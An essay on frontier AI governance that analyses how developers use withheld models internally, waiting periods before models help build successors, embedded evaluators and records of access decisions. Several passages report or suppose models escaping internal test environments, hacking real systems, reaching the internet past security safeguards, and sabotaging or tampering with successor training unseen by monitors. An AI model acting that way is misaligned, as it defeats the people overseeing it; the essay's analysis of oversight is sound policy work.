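A developer that withholds a model from customers, rivals and foreign governments usually still lets its own staff use it. The difference between the models a developer uses itself and those it lets others use is called the internal-external gap. Critics often treat this gap as the most telling sign of a developer's purpose, because a developer that calls a model too dangerous to release, then uses it to build a better one, keeps the model's most valuable use for itself.

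A limit on the developer's own use is also a costly signal in Spence's sense, so it is hard to fake. If Harrow, the invented company that wants to prevent attacks, bars its researchers from a new model for three months, it loses some time. But if Linden did the same, it would give up the advantage it restricted the model to gain.

### How large the gap is

The evidence on the size of the gap is scattered. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for weeks before the company announced it in April. By late November, Mills reported, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sold. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of them, a "research" version of Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. These results show that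 both companies had strong models to themselves in the autumn, but not for how long. A model far ahead in mathematics may also be only slightly ahead at other work.

A gap of a few months matters more when models improve quickly. From August to October, staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

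The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, so progress on messier work may be slower. If the pace of improvement has doubled, keeping a model to itself for three months gives Anthropic the lead that six months used to give.

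METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If both figures are right, AI adds roughly nine months of progress at the old rate to each year of Anthropic's work. Some of that help presumably came from models anyone can buy, so nine months is an upper limit on what the company gains by keeping models to itself.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the models accelerated R&D. A reader who relied on the company's publications would therefore have underestimated the value of using the models internally.

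### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

Amodei's essay of 30 November disclosed several steps, and news reports conflated some of them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), for example, described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but they apply to pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. Anthropic has also paused releases and has not set a date for resuming them.

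| Step | Who goes without | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying pretraining of the next model | Everyone, including Anthropic | At least six weeks, until January |
| Pausing general release of new frontier models | The public | Until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve |
| Delaying full internal use of one frontier model | Anthropic's staff, in part | While Anthropic tested it and strengthened its monitoring |
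| Waiting before using a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic's capabilities researchers | 14 days, as an experiment |

By itself, the pause on general release widens the gap, because the developer's staff can keep using the model while the public waits. The other steps limit Anthropic too. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the 14-day wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier". Of these steps, the wait most directly affects the use critics worry about.

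Amodei wants the law to go further. He proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could lengthen substantially, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without people directing or understanding the work. He pointed out that companies have long used models for much simpler parts of AI development, such as writing code that filters data, so lawmakers would have to draw a line between the two.

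Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated what these steps would achieve. He works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and thinks AI research should pause as soon as possible, so he is not an admirer of modest measures. His group's model gave these median delays:

- The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, which he thought was a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.
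- The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks.
- A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

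The model's forecasts have wide uncertainty, but in them the announcement that drew the headlines reduces Anthropic's lead very little, while the less conspicuous 14-day wait would reduce it more if it lasted. Even so, 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. A company trying to look restrained would choose a short wait, but so would one that feared losing ground to competitors that weren't waiting. Amodei wrote that he hoped to lead the rest of the industry by example.

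### Patel's proposal

On 2 December the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel proposed a stricter rule. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, welcomed Amodei's waiting period but wanted the public to have the model while the developer waited. No model could help to build its successor until it had been on public release for at least 90 days. He argued as follows:

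1. Building the next generation of AI is the most dangerous thing anyone can do with a model, because the successor will be able to do everything the current model can and more.
2. A developer that doesn't trust its safeguards well enough to let the public use a model therefore has even less reason to trust that model to build a successor.
3. The problems a developer must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before using the model this way. If its monitors can't catch a user getting help with a bioweapon, they can't be relied on to catch AI agents tampering with the next model's training data.
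4. Without a rule, the gap will grow. Releasing a model takes filters, legal work, arrangements with cloud companies and extra training for ordinary tasks, all of which slow the developer down. The income from a release will matter less to a company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first.
5. A public release would let many more people find a model's faults, show governments what AI can do, and prevent the leading company from concentrating power in its own hands.

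Under Patel's proposal, developers could take as long as they needed to build safeguards before releasing a model, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research. In his example, a company could use Mythos for AI research as long as Fable, the filtered version, had also been available to the public.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but had no public model of that class until it released Fable 5 on 9 June. Under Patel's rule, the company could not have used such a model in capabilities research until 7 September, 90 days after that release. If the 90 days had started again when Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, the date would have been 29 September, and a government order would have slowed the company's research as well as its sales.

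A wait this long could also prevent a developer from using a model to build its immediate successor. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every 60 days. With a 14-day wait, it can use each model for 46 days to help build the next one. With a 90-day wait, it can't use a model until it is already building the second successor. If the developer also needs 30 days to prepare a public release, Patel's rule makes it wait 120 days, by which time it has finished two successors without the model's help.

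### Objections to releasing first

The main objection is that release increases the risk of misuse. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a model to attack a hospital if they could. Ten million customers would include about 100 such people, and filters that stopped 99 of them would still let one through. A staff of 3,000 would probably include none, and the company knows who its employees are and can log what they do. The same safeguards might therefore be good enough inside the company but not outside it.

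This undermines the third step of Patel's argument. A company could be good at catching strangers who disguise dangerous requests and bad at catching an AI agent that sabotages the company's work. A perfectly obedient model would be safe with honest researchers but very dangerous with criminals. Patel's argument is much stronger if the model itself is untrustworthy. The cover stories that Mills's sources described would also fool monitors inside the company.

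Patel could reply that his rule never forces a developer to release a dangerous model, since the developer can hold it back and do without its help. But holding it back would slow the developer's research, so the rule would reward a company for releasing a model before its filters were ready. At present, Anthropic's researchers can wait for better filters because the delay doesn't stop their work. Under the rule, the company would lose a week of research for every week spent improving the filters. A regulator would have to check the safeguards before starting the 90 days, or the rule could increase the misuse it assumes developers will prevent.

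Under the exception for AI research, the public version would refuse to help with that work, so the developer would still have sole use of the ability that Patel thinks most likely to concentrate power. Fable 5 had a similar restriction in June, when it gave weaker help to people building frontier models. The exception would stop hostile governments from using the model to speed up their own AI programmes, but it would also stop universities and small competitors from doing so. Universities and small competitors would learn more about the model from 90 days of public use, but they couldn't use it for AI research as its developer could.

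Patel wants the rule to bind the whole industry, because a company that followed it alone would fall behind. But an American law wouldn't bind developers in China, who could copy a public model through its answers more easily than one kept inside a company. A short American delay might be worth that risk if it revealed faults in time to fix them. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) defends the order Patel wants, arguing that a developer should take the lower-stakes risk of release before the higher-stakes risk of letting the model build its successor. That order works only if the two risks have the same source.

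### Which dangers remain inside the company

Whether the gap is innocent depends on the danger the developer names. Keeping a model inside the company is a good response to some dangers and almost no response to others:

| Danger | Does keeping the model inside reduce it? | What else a worried developer would limit |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use the model | Yes, greatly | Which employees can switch off safeguards |
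| Rivals copy it through its answers | Yes | Very little |
| Thieves take the weights | Slightly | Who can reach the weights, and when to train a model worth stealing |
| The model breaks its own rules | Not for the work it does inside | Its access to networks, and the work it does unwatched |
| AI research outruns people's ability to check it | No | Its use in building a successor |

Models have already broken rules inside companies without any customer misusing them. CyberScoop wrote that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments, and that some hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective. In September, according to Lotz, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

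A useful test is therefore whether a developer limits its own use of a model when the risk it cites also applies to that use. If a company withholds a model only because criminals might use it, the company can reasonably let a small, supervised staff keep using it. If it says the model might deceive people or act without permission, we would expect it to restrict its own use as well. If it gave that warning but let thousands of its agents work on the next model, it would be acting as if it didn't believe the warning.

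Anthropic partly passes this test. It paused releases because of misuse, and it limited its own use of one model while it improved monitoring and controls. Neither OpenAI's delay in September nor Anthropic's internal limits prove much about motives, however, because a company that wants control also has reason to fear a model that attacks the company's own servers. Linden would fix that problem as quickly as Harrow. Limits that slow a company's research after its model has passed the internal checks are better evidence, since they reduce the company's lead and mainly protect other people. The 14-day wait is partly a limit of this kind, though Anthropic could also use the time for testing it would have wanted to do anyway.

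Some people in the debate would make this gap permanent. Mills described a proposal to keep the most advanced models inside the top AI companies and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. A hospital might then buy a repaired network but never be able to use the model that repaired it. This would greatly reduce misuse, but the developer would decide which problems the best model worked on, and for whom. If the model were restricted because it was unreliable, the arrangement would also leave it at work inside the company, the place Patel considers most dangerous.

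### What the law requires about internal use

Outsiders can apply the test only if they know how a developer uses its unreleased models. As passed in 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A developer must publish a report on a model only when it makes that model available to others, so the public may learn how a company handles internal models in general without learning that a particular one exists. New York's RAISE Act, which largely follows California's, takes effect in January 2027.

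The EU's AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market. Its preamble says the duties on general-purpose models shouldn't apply to a model used purely for internal processes, as long as that use isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. Using a model to build the next commercial model might well count as essential, but a developer could argue that the model is only a research tool.

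In the passages that Lifland quoted, Amodei proposed requiring companies to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. He also proposed letting the government block internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supported this power but doubted that any procedure could avoid disputed judgements while the science of assessing these risks is so immature.

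## Independent review and records of access decisions

Amodei wants officials to follow a set procedure when they block a company from using its own model. A hospital has no comparable protection when a developer denies it access. It may be able to apply again, but the same company will decide.

An independent review is an examination of a decision by someone who gains nothing from the outcome. Companies and officials use the phrase loosely, so it helps to ask four questions about any reviewer:

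1. Who appoints and pays it?
2. What may it see?
3. Can it reverse the decision?
4. Can it publish what it finds?

Under the CREATES Act, the FDA decides whether a generic company can handle a dangerous drug safely. The brand company doesn't choose the agency and has to accept its decision. Linden, the hypothetical developer that wants an advantage for its partners, could instead hire a consultant, show it ten files that make Linden look good, and keep the report private. Linden could still truthfully announce that an outsider had reviewed its decisions.

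### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic began its independent evaluations with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though it said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need independence and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The arrangement with Accenture is hard to reconcile with that standard.

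METR fits it better because donations pay for its work, although it discloses that AI companies have given it model access and free usage. Six of its staff now work in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

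In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". A company would want to keep such information from its competitors whether it feared a race or was protecting its lead. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

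OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

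| Evaluator | Who appoints and pays it | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose it; donors fund it | About what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Its findings, after Anthropic's redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic chose it and pays it | Access comparable to an employee's, with details still open | No agreed rules yet |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI chose it | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and pre-approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
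| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI approves its staff; it takes no fee | A handful of models, and selected tests and transcripts | A report on released models only, after redactions |

None of the published terms lets an evaluator reverse a company's decision. The closest they come is a right to complain. Transluce, a nonprofit, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

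These evaluators don't review refusals of access either. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. All four areas in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concern models that might subvert human control. By early November, METR had published mostly model evaluations, reviews of companies' risk reports and tests of their monitoring.

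Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) comes closest to describing independent review of access decisions. It describes evaluators who "follow the decisions that govern how those models are built and deployed", and choosing who receives a model is arguably one of those decisions. But the tasks it lists for Accenture are testing models and their safeguards. A water company that Anthropic has refused can't ask these evaluators to review its case.

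The evaluators can still help with confounding. Comparing gatekeepers works only if outsiders can check how dangerous each one's model is, and METR has already publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's account.

Anthropic's Glasswing announcement in April said that an independent third-party body bringing together companies and governments "might be the ideal home" for large cybersecurity projects. That body would have run the projects, but the announcement gave it no role in reviewing who got access. In October, Anthropic instead moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of its own programme, in an update that mentions no outside body. The idea may return in another form, because the company has set a target of 15 December for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators.

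### Who reviews the government

The embedded evaluators are partly a response to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before the standards exist. A company could probably keep this promise even if its auditor never reviewed a refused access application. The auditors will examine companies, and the officials who approve partner lists will remain unaudited.

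Courts could have reviewed the June order against Anthropic, but only on narrow grounds. The export control statute exempts decisions made under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, which Americans usually use to challenge arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. A challenger has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them, as Legion LegalTech did in June. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, apparently before any judge had ruled, and courts seldom decide a dispute that has already ended. Officials can therefore avoid defending a short restriction in court by withdrawing it when it is challenged. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, by contrast, lasted long enough for a judge to rule on it.

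The federal framework has a related weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the assessments. Agencies would still make the final decision. The paper also recommends that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

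These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which spent much of the year in a legal fight with Anthropic. They would be good judges of whether a model can hack a power station, but their dependence on the department would make it hard for them to judge whether it acted out of hostility towards the company.

### Bills and other proposals

Congress has three major proposals on frontier AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside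 AI companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most for independence, because a company couldn't choose or dismiss the evaluators the government placed there. But the blocking powers in all three proposals are aimed at models that too many people can use. A developer that refused access to every hospital in the country wouldn't obviously violate any of the proposals. The new regulator would also belong to the department that issued the June order.

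A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress addresses that last worry. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the bill, which Politico published in October. Under it, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Had it been law in June, Lutnick would have had to show a judge the evidence about Fable 5, and Anthropic could have answered that weaker models found the same flaws. Safety advocates thought the bill too weak. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic agreed to rewrite that wording. The court would review the government's restrictions on developers, so the bill wouldn't help customers whom a developer had shut out.

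The Center for American Progress proposes giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models. Any restriction, whatever its legal authority, would be subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Covering every legal authority matters because the June order relied on export law, and actions under that law already face little review. The override would be the weakest protection because, since the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress can cancel an executive action only by passing a law. The president can veto such a law, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

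Some critics of Project Glasswing would take the choice of partners away from developers. An outside body would write the criteria, an independent regulator answerable to elected politicians would apply them, and AISI would have a right to test the strongest models. Supporters of this approach argue that even a modest rule, such as giving a model first to credible defenders, requires someone to decide which governments and companies are credible, and that a company's staff have no mandate to do so. This is a persuasive argument about who should choose, but the regulator would face the same disputes, and a country outside its jurisdiction would have no more say than it has now.

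### What a record of a decision should hold

Any of these reviewers would need records. Suppose a water utility called Tarn Valley applies to Linden for its restricted model. A useful log entry, written on the day of the decision, might look like this:

| What the entry holds | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Applicant and request | Tarn Valley Water, which supplies 90,000 homes; access for four staff to test its own pump controls |
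| Evidence supplied | Security audit from May; identity checks and hardware keys for all four |
| Rule applied | Version 3, clause 2: essential services with an audit less than a year old |
| Security reviewer's recommendation | Approve |
| Danger cited against access | A thief could take over a staff account |
| Milder options considered | None |
| Commercial links | Buys its network security from a competitor of a Linden partner |
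| Others consulted | Head of partnerships, 14 September |
| Officials involved | None |
| Decision | Refused by a vice-president, 16 September |
| Reason given to the applicant | "Does not meet programme requirements" |

A reader would learn almost nothing from the last two lines alone. The earlier lines show that the utility met the published rule, that the person who checked its security wanted to admit it, and that a colleague responsible for partners got involved two days before the refusal. This doesn't prove favouritism, since the vice-president may have heard of a recent break-in at Tarn Valley, but a reviewer would know whom to question and what to ask.

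The log needs an entry for every application, including approvals, because a refusal looks suspicious only when a similar applicant was approved. Each entry should also include the rule's version number, because a reviewer has to judge the decision by the rule in force that day. Anthropic, for example, changed its published rules during October.

Linden could rewrite awkward entries before the reviewer arrived. To help prevent this, a gatekeeper could publish a cryptographic hash of its whole log every month. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. A reviewer who later received the log could compute the hash again, and any difference would reveal tampering. Anthropic used this method in April, when it published a hash of the details of flaws that nobody had yet repaired. The hash can't reveal an application that Linden never entered,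 so the reviewer should also ask refused applicants to come forward and check that their applications appear in the log.

### Publishing counts when the details are secret

Developers' reports on a new model's dangers can run to hundreds of pages, but Anthropic and OpenAI still haven't promised figures on the applications for access they refuse. Refusals aren't hard to count. Anthropic has published half-yearly totals of the accounts it banned, the appeals it received and the bans it reversed. Transluce will report which kinds of access it asked OpenAI for, which requests OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. An applicant to Daybreak could do the same, but only about its own requests.

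American surveillance law offers a precedent for publishing counts of secret decisions. A national security letter is an FBI demand for customer records that needs no judge's approval and usually forbids the company to reveal it. Since 2015 the USA FREEDOM Act has let companies publish the number they receive as a range. A company can report the letters separately from secret court orders in bands of 500, beginning with 0–499, or combine every kind of national security demand into an annual figure in bands of 100, which it must wait a year to publish. Intelligence officials have to publish their own annual total.

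If developers and the White House each published how many names officials had struck from the developers' partner lists, the public could check one figure against the other.

However, wide bands would hide how often a developer refuses access. Suppose a developer receives 124 applications from newcomers and refuses 43. In bands of 100, it would report 100–199 applications and 0–99 refusals, which fits any refusal rate from zero to 99%. In bands of 10, it would report 120–129 applications and 40–49 refusals, so the rate must lie between 31% and 41%. That is precise enough to compare with the rate for existing customers, without naming any applicant.

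Someone also has to check the counts. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general compared FBI case files in four field offices with the bureau's central database and found about 17% more national security letters in the files than in the database. Congress had been relying on figures from that database.

### Capture, state control and delay

Reviewers can grow close to the people they review. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, works in a shared research centre that also hosts employees of AI laboratories, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. He notes that METR disclosed its staff's social ties to the companies, and thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners is also weak, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

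METR's published disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against capture, but a review of access would create new conflicts. Accenture uses Claude heavily and advises companies that compete for the same tools, so if it reviewed refusals, it would be judging its clients' rivals. A better reviewer would be funded by a pool that every developer paid into, would not choose its own cases, and would have no access of its own. METR has already examined four developers in one exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A reviewer with several companies' logs could also compare their decisions, and would notice if OpenAI had admitted an applicant whom Anthropic had refused on the same evidence.

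A state reviewer would be harder to capture in this way, but it might want control itself. Officials who can read every developer's log learn which companies have strong defences and which foreign agencies use American models. They could use a review to punish a developer or to demand access for their friends. Splitting the work would reduce this danger. One body would inspect the records, a court would hear challenges to government orders, and neither would have a say in choosing partners.

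Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects for a different reason. She thinks it is too early to talk of audits because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might escape human control. She prefers that companies publish their evidence so that many people can argue about it. This is a strong point about danger ratings, but it applies much less to Tarn Valley's refusal, since checking whether a utility had a recent audit requires no new science.

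The need for speed is a better reason to limit what a reviewer can do before a decision. The Apollo and Transluce pilots at OpenAI will last four months and six weeks respectively, and the June order lasted 18 days. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the delay is manageable for centres that already have secure buildings and trained staff. For access decisions, the gatekeeper could act at once and the reviewer could read the log afterwards. Reversing a refusal needs more care, because a reviewer who wrongly admits a criminal can't take back what the criminal finds. The reviewer could instead send the refusal back for a new decision by different staff, with written reasons.

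Each reviewer also adds a place where secrets can leak. METR reported two security incidents this year, including the theft of a key to public models, and believes nobody reached sensitive information. A reviewer of access decisions wouldn't need the model's weights, but a log describing the weak points of several hundred hospitals and water companies would be worth stealing.

### Findings that would separate the motives

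The most informative records would be of cases where a company's security staff and executives disagreed. Suppose Linden's security reviewers recommended 200 applicants, 50 of them customers of firms that compete with Linden's partners, and executives rejected 16 of the 200. If competition played no part, about 4 of the 16 should be customers of those competing firms. If 13 were, favouritism would be the obvious explanation, unless the files showed that the 13 shared some weakness the reviewers had missed. The log of a company motivated by safety would instead show executives turning away a lucrative customer whom the sales staff wanted.

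Dated records would also help, because a danger assessment written after the decision to restrict access looks much more like a pretext than one that prompted the decision. When a government removes names from a partner list, a reviewer would want to know who asked for each removal and whether that person was responsible for security or for politics.

Internal messages would be the best evidence, but the present arrangements are weakest there. Assessors at OpenAI can't read Slack, and Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Staff who know that outsiders read the log will learn to write safety reasons in it, whatever their real motives. A reviewer should therefore give little weight to a single well-phrased refusal and look at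 the pattern across many, which is much harder to fake.

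## Time limits and mandatory re-review

The age of a restriction is one of the few facts that outsiders can check without seeing a gatekeeper's log. They can infer little from it while the model is still dangerous, because any responsible gatekeeper would keep restricting access. Age starts to matter once the safety reason is gone, which can happen when maintainers patch the flaws the model could exploit, the developer builds better filters, or a rival publishes an equally capable model. A restriction that continues after that needs another explanation.

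An invented example shows how quickly evidence of control-seeking can build up. Suppose again that 20% of gatekeepers seek control, and that a model has just stopped being dangerous. Each month, a safety-motivated gatekeeper has a 50% chance of opening access, since sincere organisations can be slow too, and a control-seeking one has a 10% chance. Each month that access stays restricted then multiplies the odds that the gatekeeper seeks control by 90 ÷ 50, or 1.8.

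| Months of restriction after the danger ended | Chance that the gatekeeper seeks control |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 6 | 89% |

The real figures would rise more slowly because the months aren't independent evidence. An organisation that is slow in the first month will probably be slow in the second. The calculation also depends on knowing when the danger ended, which is usually what people disagree about.

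### Three designs

A gatekeeper can plan the end of a restriction in three ways:

- *End date.* The restriction stops on a day set in advance, whatever has happened by then.
- *End condition.* It stops when something happens, such as a filter passing a test. Until then it continues, and nobody has to defend it.
- *Periodic renewal.* It stops at regular intervals unless the gatekeeper persuades a reviewer that the danger remains.

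A sunset clause, which ends a restriction on a set date unless somebody renews it, combines an end date with the possibility of renewal. Real restrictions on AI models have mostly used dates and conditions:

| Restriction | What ends it | Who decides that it is over |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | A loose schedule, with a review at each stage | OpenAI |
| Mythos-class models, from April 2026 | Strong enough safeguards | Anthropic |
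| The government's first look under Executive Order 14409 | 30 days at most | Officials and the developer, within that limit |
| Trusted partners' early access under the same order | Nothing in the published text | Officials and the developer |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | A date in January, which Anthropic may put back | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's pause on general release, November 2026 | Better filters against misuse | Anthropic |

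In none of these cases does an outsider rule on whether the reason still holds.

### GPT-2's schedule

OpenAI released GPT-2, a text-generating model, in four sizes during 2019: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the gaps gave the company time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. There is still no standard length for such gaps, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

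In August, OpenAI planned to release the largest version of GPT-2 within a few months unless its research partners found a serious problem or people misused the 774-million-parameter version. Release was therefore the default, and stopping it would require evidence. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the largest version was already achieving less.

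The evidence was mixed. OpenAI reported in November that one partner had shown extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But readers rated the largest version's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already public (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72), and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its software for detecting GPT-2's text was right about 95% of the time, but in August OpenAI had thought such software would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. If OpenAI had promised to wait for a reliable detector, it might never have released the model.

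Other developers had published larger models since August, so most of the original reason for staging GPT-2's release had gone before the last stage. OpenAI openly gave a different reason for continuing, which was to complete the plan as a test case for developers of more powerful models. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI kept to its schedule, but it gave up very little by publishing GPT-2, so this is weak evidence of how a company would treat a model worth billions.

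### Anthropic's end conditions

Amodei has since said that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger cyber safeguards, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote. Outsiders could observe only the second half of those four months, because Anthropic didn't announce Mythos Preview until April. Some of the first half would have gone on the testing and preparation that any launch needs.

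In April, Anthropic set a deadline for reporting on Project Glasswing but none for opening access, which depended on safeguards it hadn't defined. In June it acted on that condition by releasing Fable 5 for general use, but it kept Mythos 5 restricted. Dianne Penn, a senior product manager, said there was no clear timeline for making Mythos 5 available to more vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use and again limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

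Anthropic has restricted one class of model under three names: Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. A time limit that restarted with each new name might never run out. The limit should therefore apply to a capability, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack, and restart only if a new model can do something significantly more dangerous.

The November pause on general release has a similar end condition. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as CyberScoop quoted him, and that the pause would last until the company improved them. Anthropic builds and tests the filters and sets the standard they must meet. Linden, the invented developer that wants an advantage for its partners, could announce the same condition and then prolong the pause by assigning only two engineers to the work.

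A company's actions to meet its own condition are therefore better evidence than the condition itself. Nolan reported that Anthropic had already indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work before the staff transfers Amodei announced in November. Linden would be reluctant to do that. A condition that the gatekeeper can't influence would be better still. If a developer promised to open access once a freely available model matched its own in AISI's tests, it couldn't delay access by working slowly.

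### The order's 30 days

Under the text of Executive Order 14409 published in the Federal Register, the government may have a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give it to "other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the window the same way. The 30 days therefore end when selected partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer.

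The published order also sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether it covers a model, and no date on which a hospital outside the chosen group can buy the model. If a developer submits a model on 1 September and the NSA takes three weeks to decide that the order covers it, the government has the model from 22 September to 22 October, and the partners get it after that. Just Security pointed out that the government's access might last longer than 30 days, because the developer could agree to extend it. The secret federal framework may set limits that the order doesn't.

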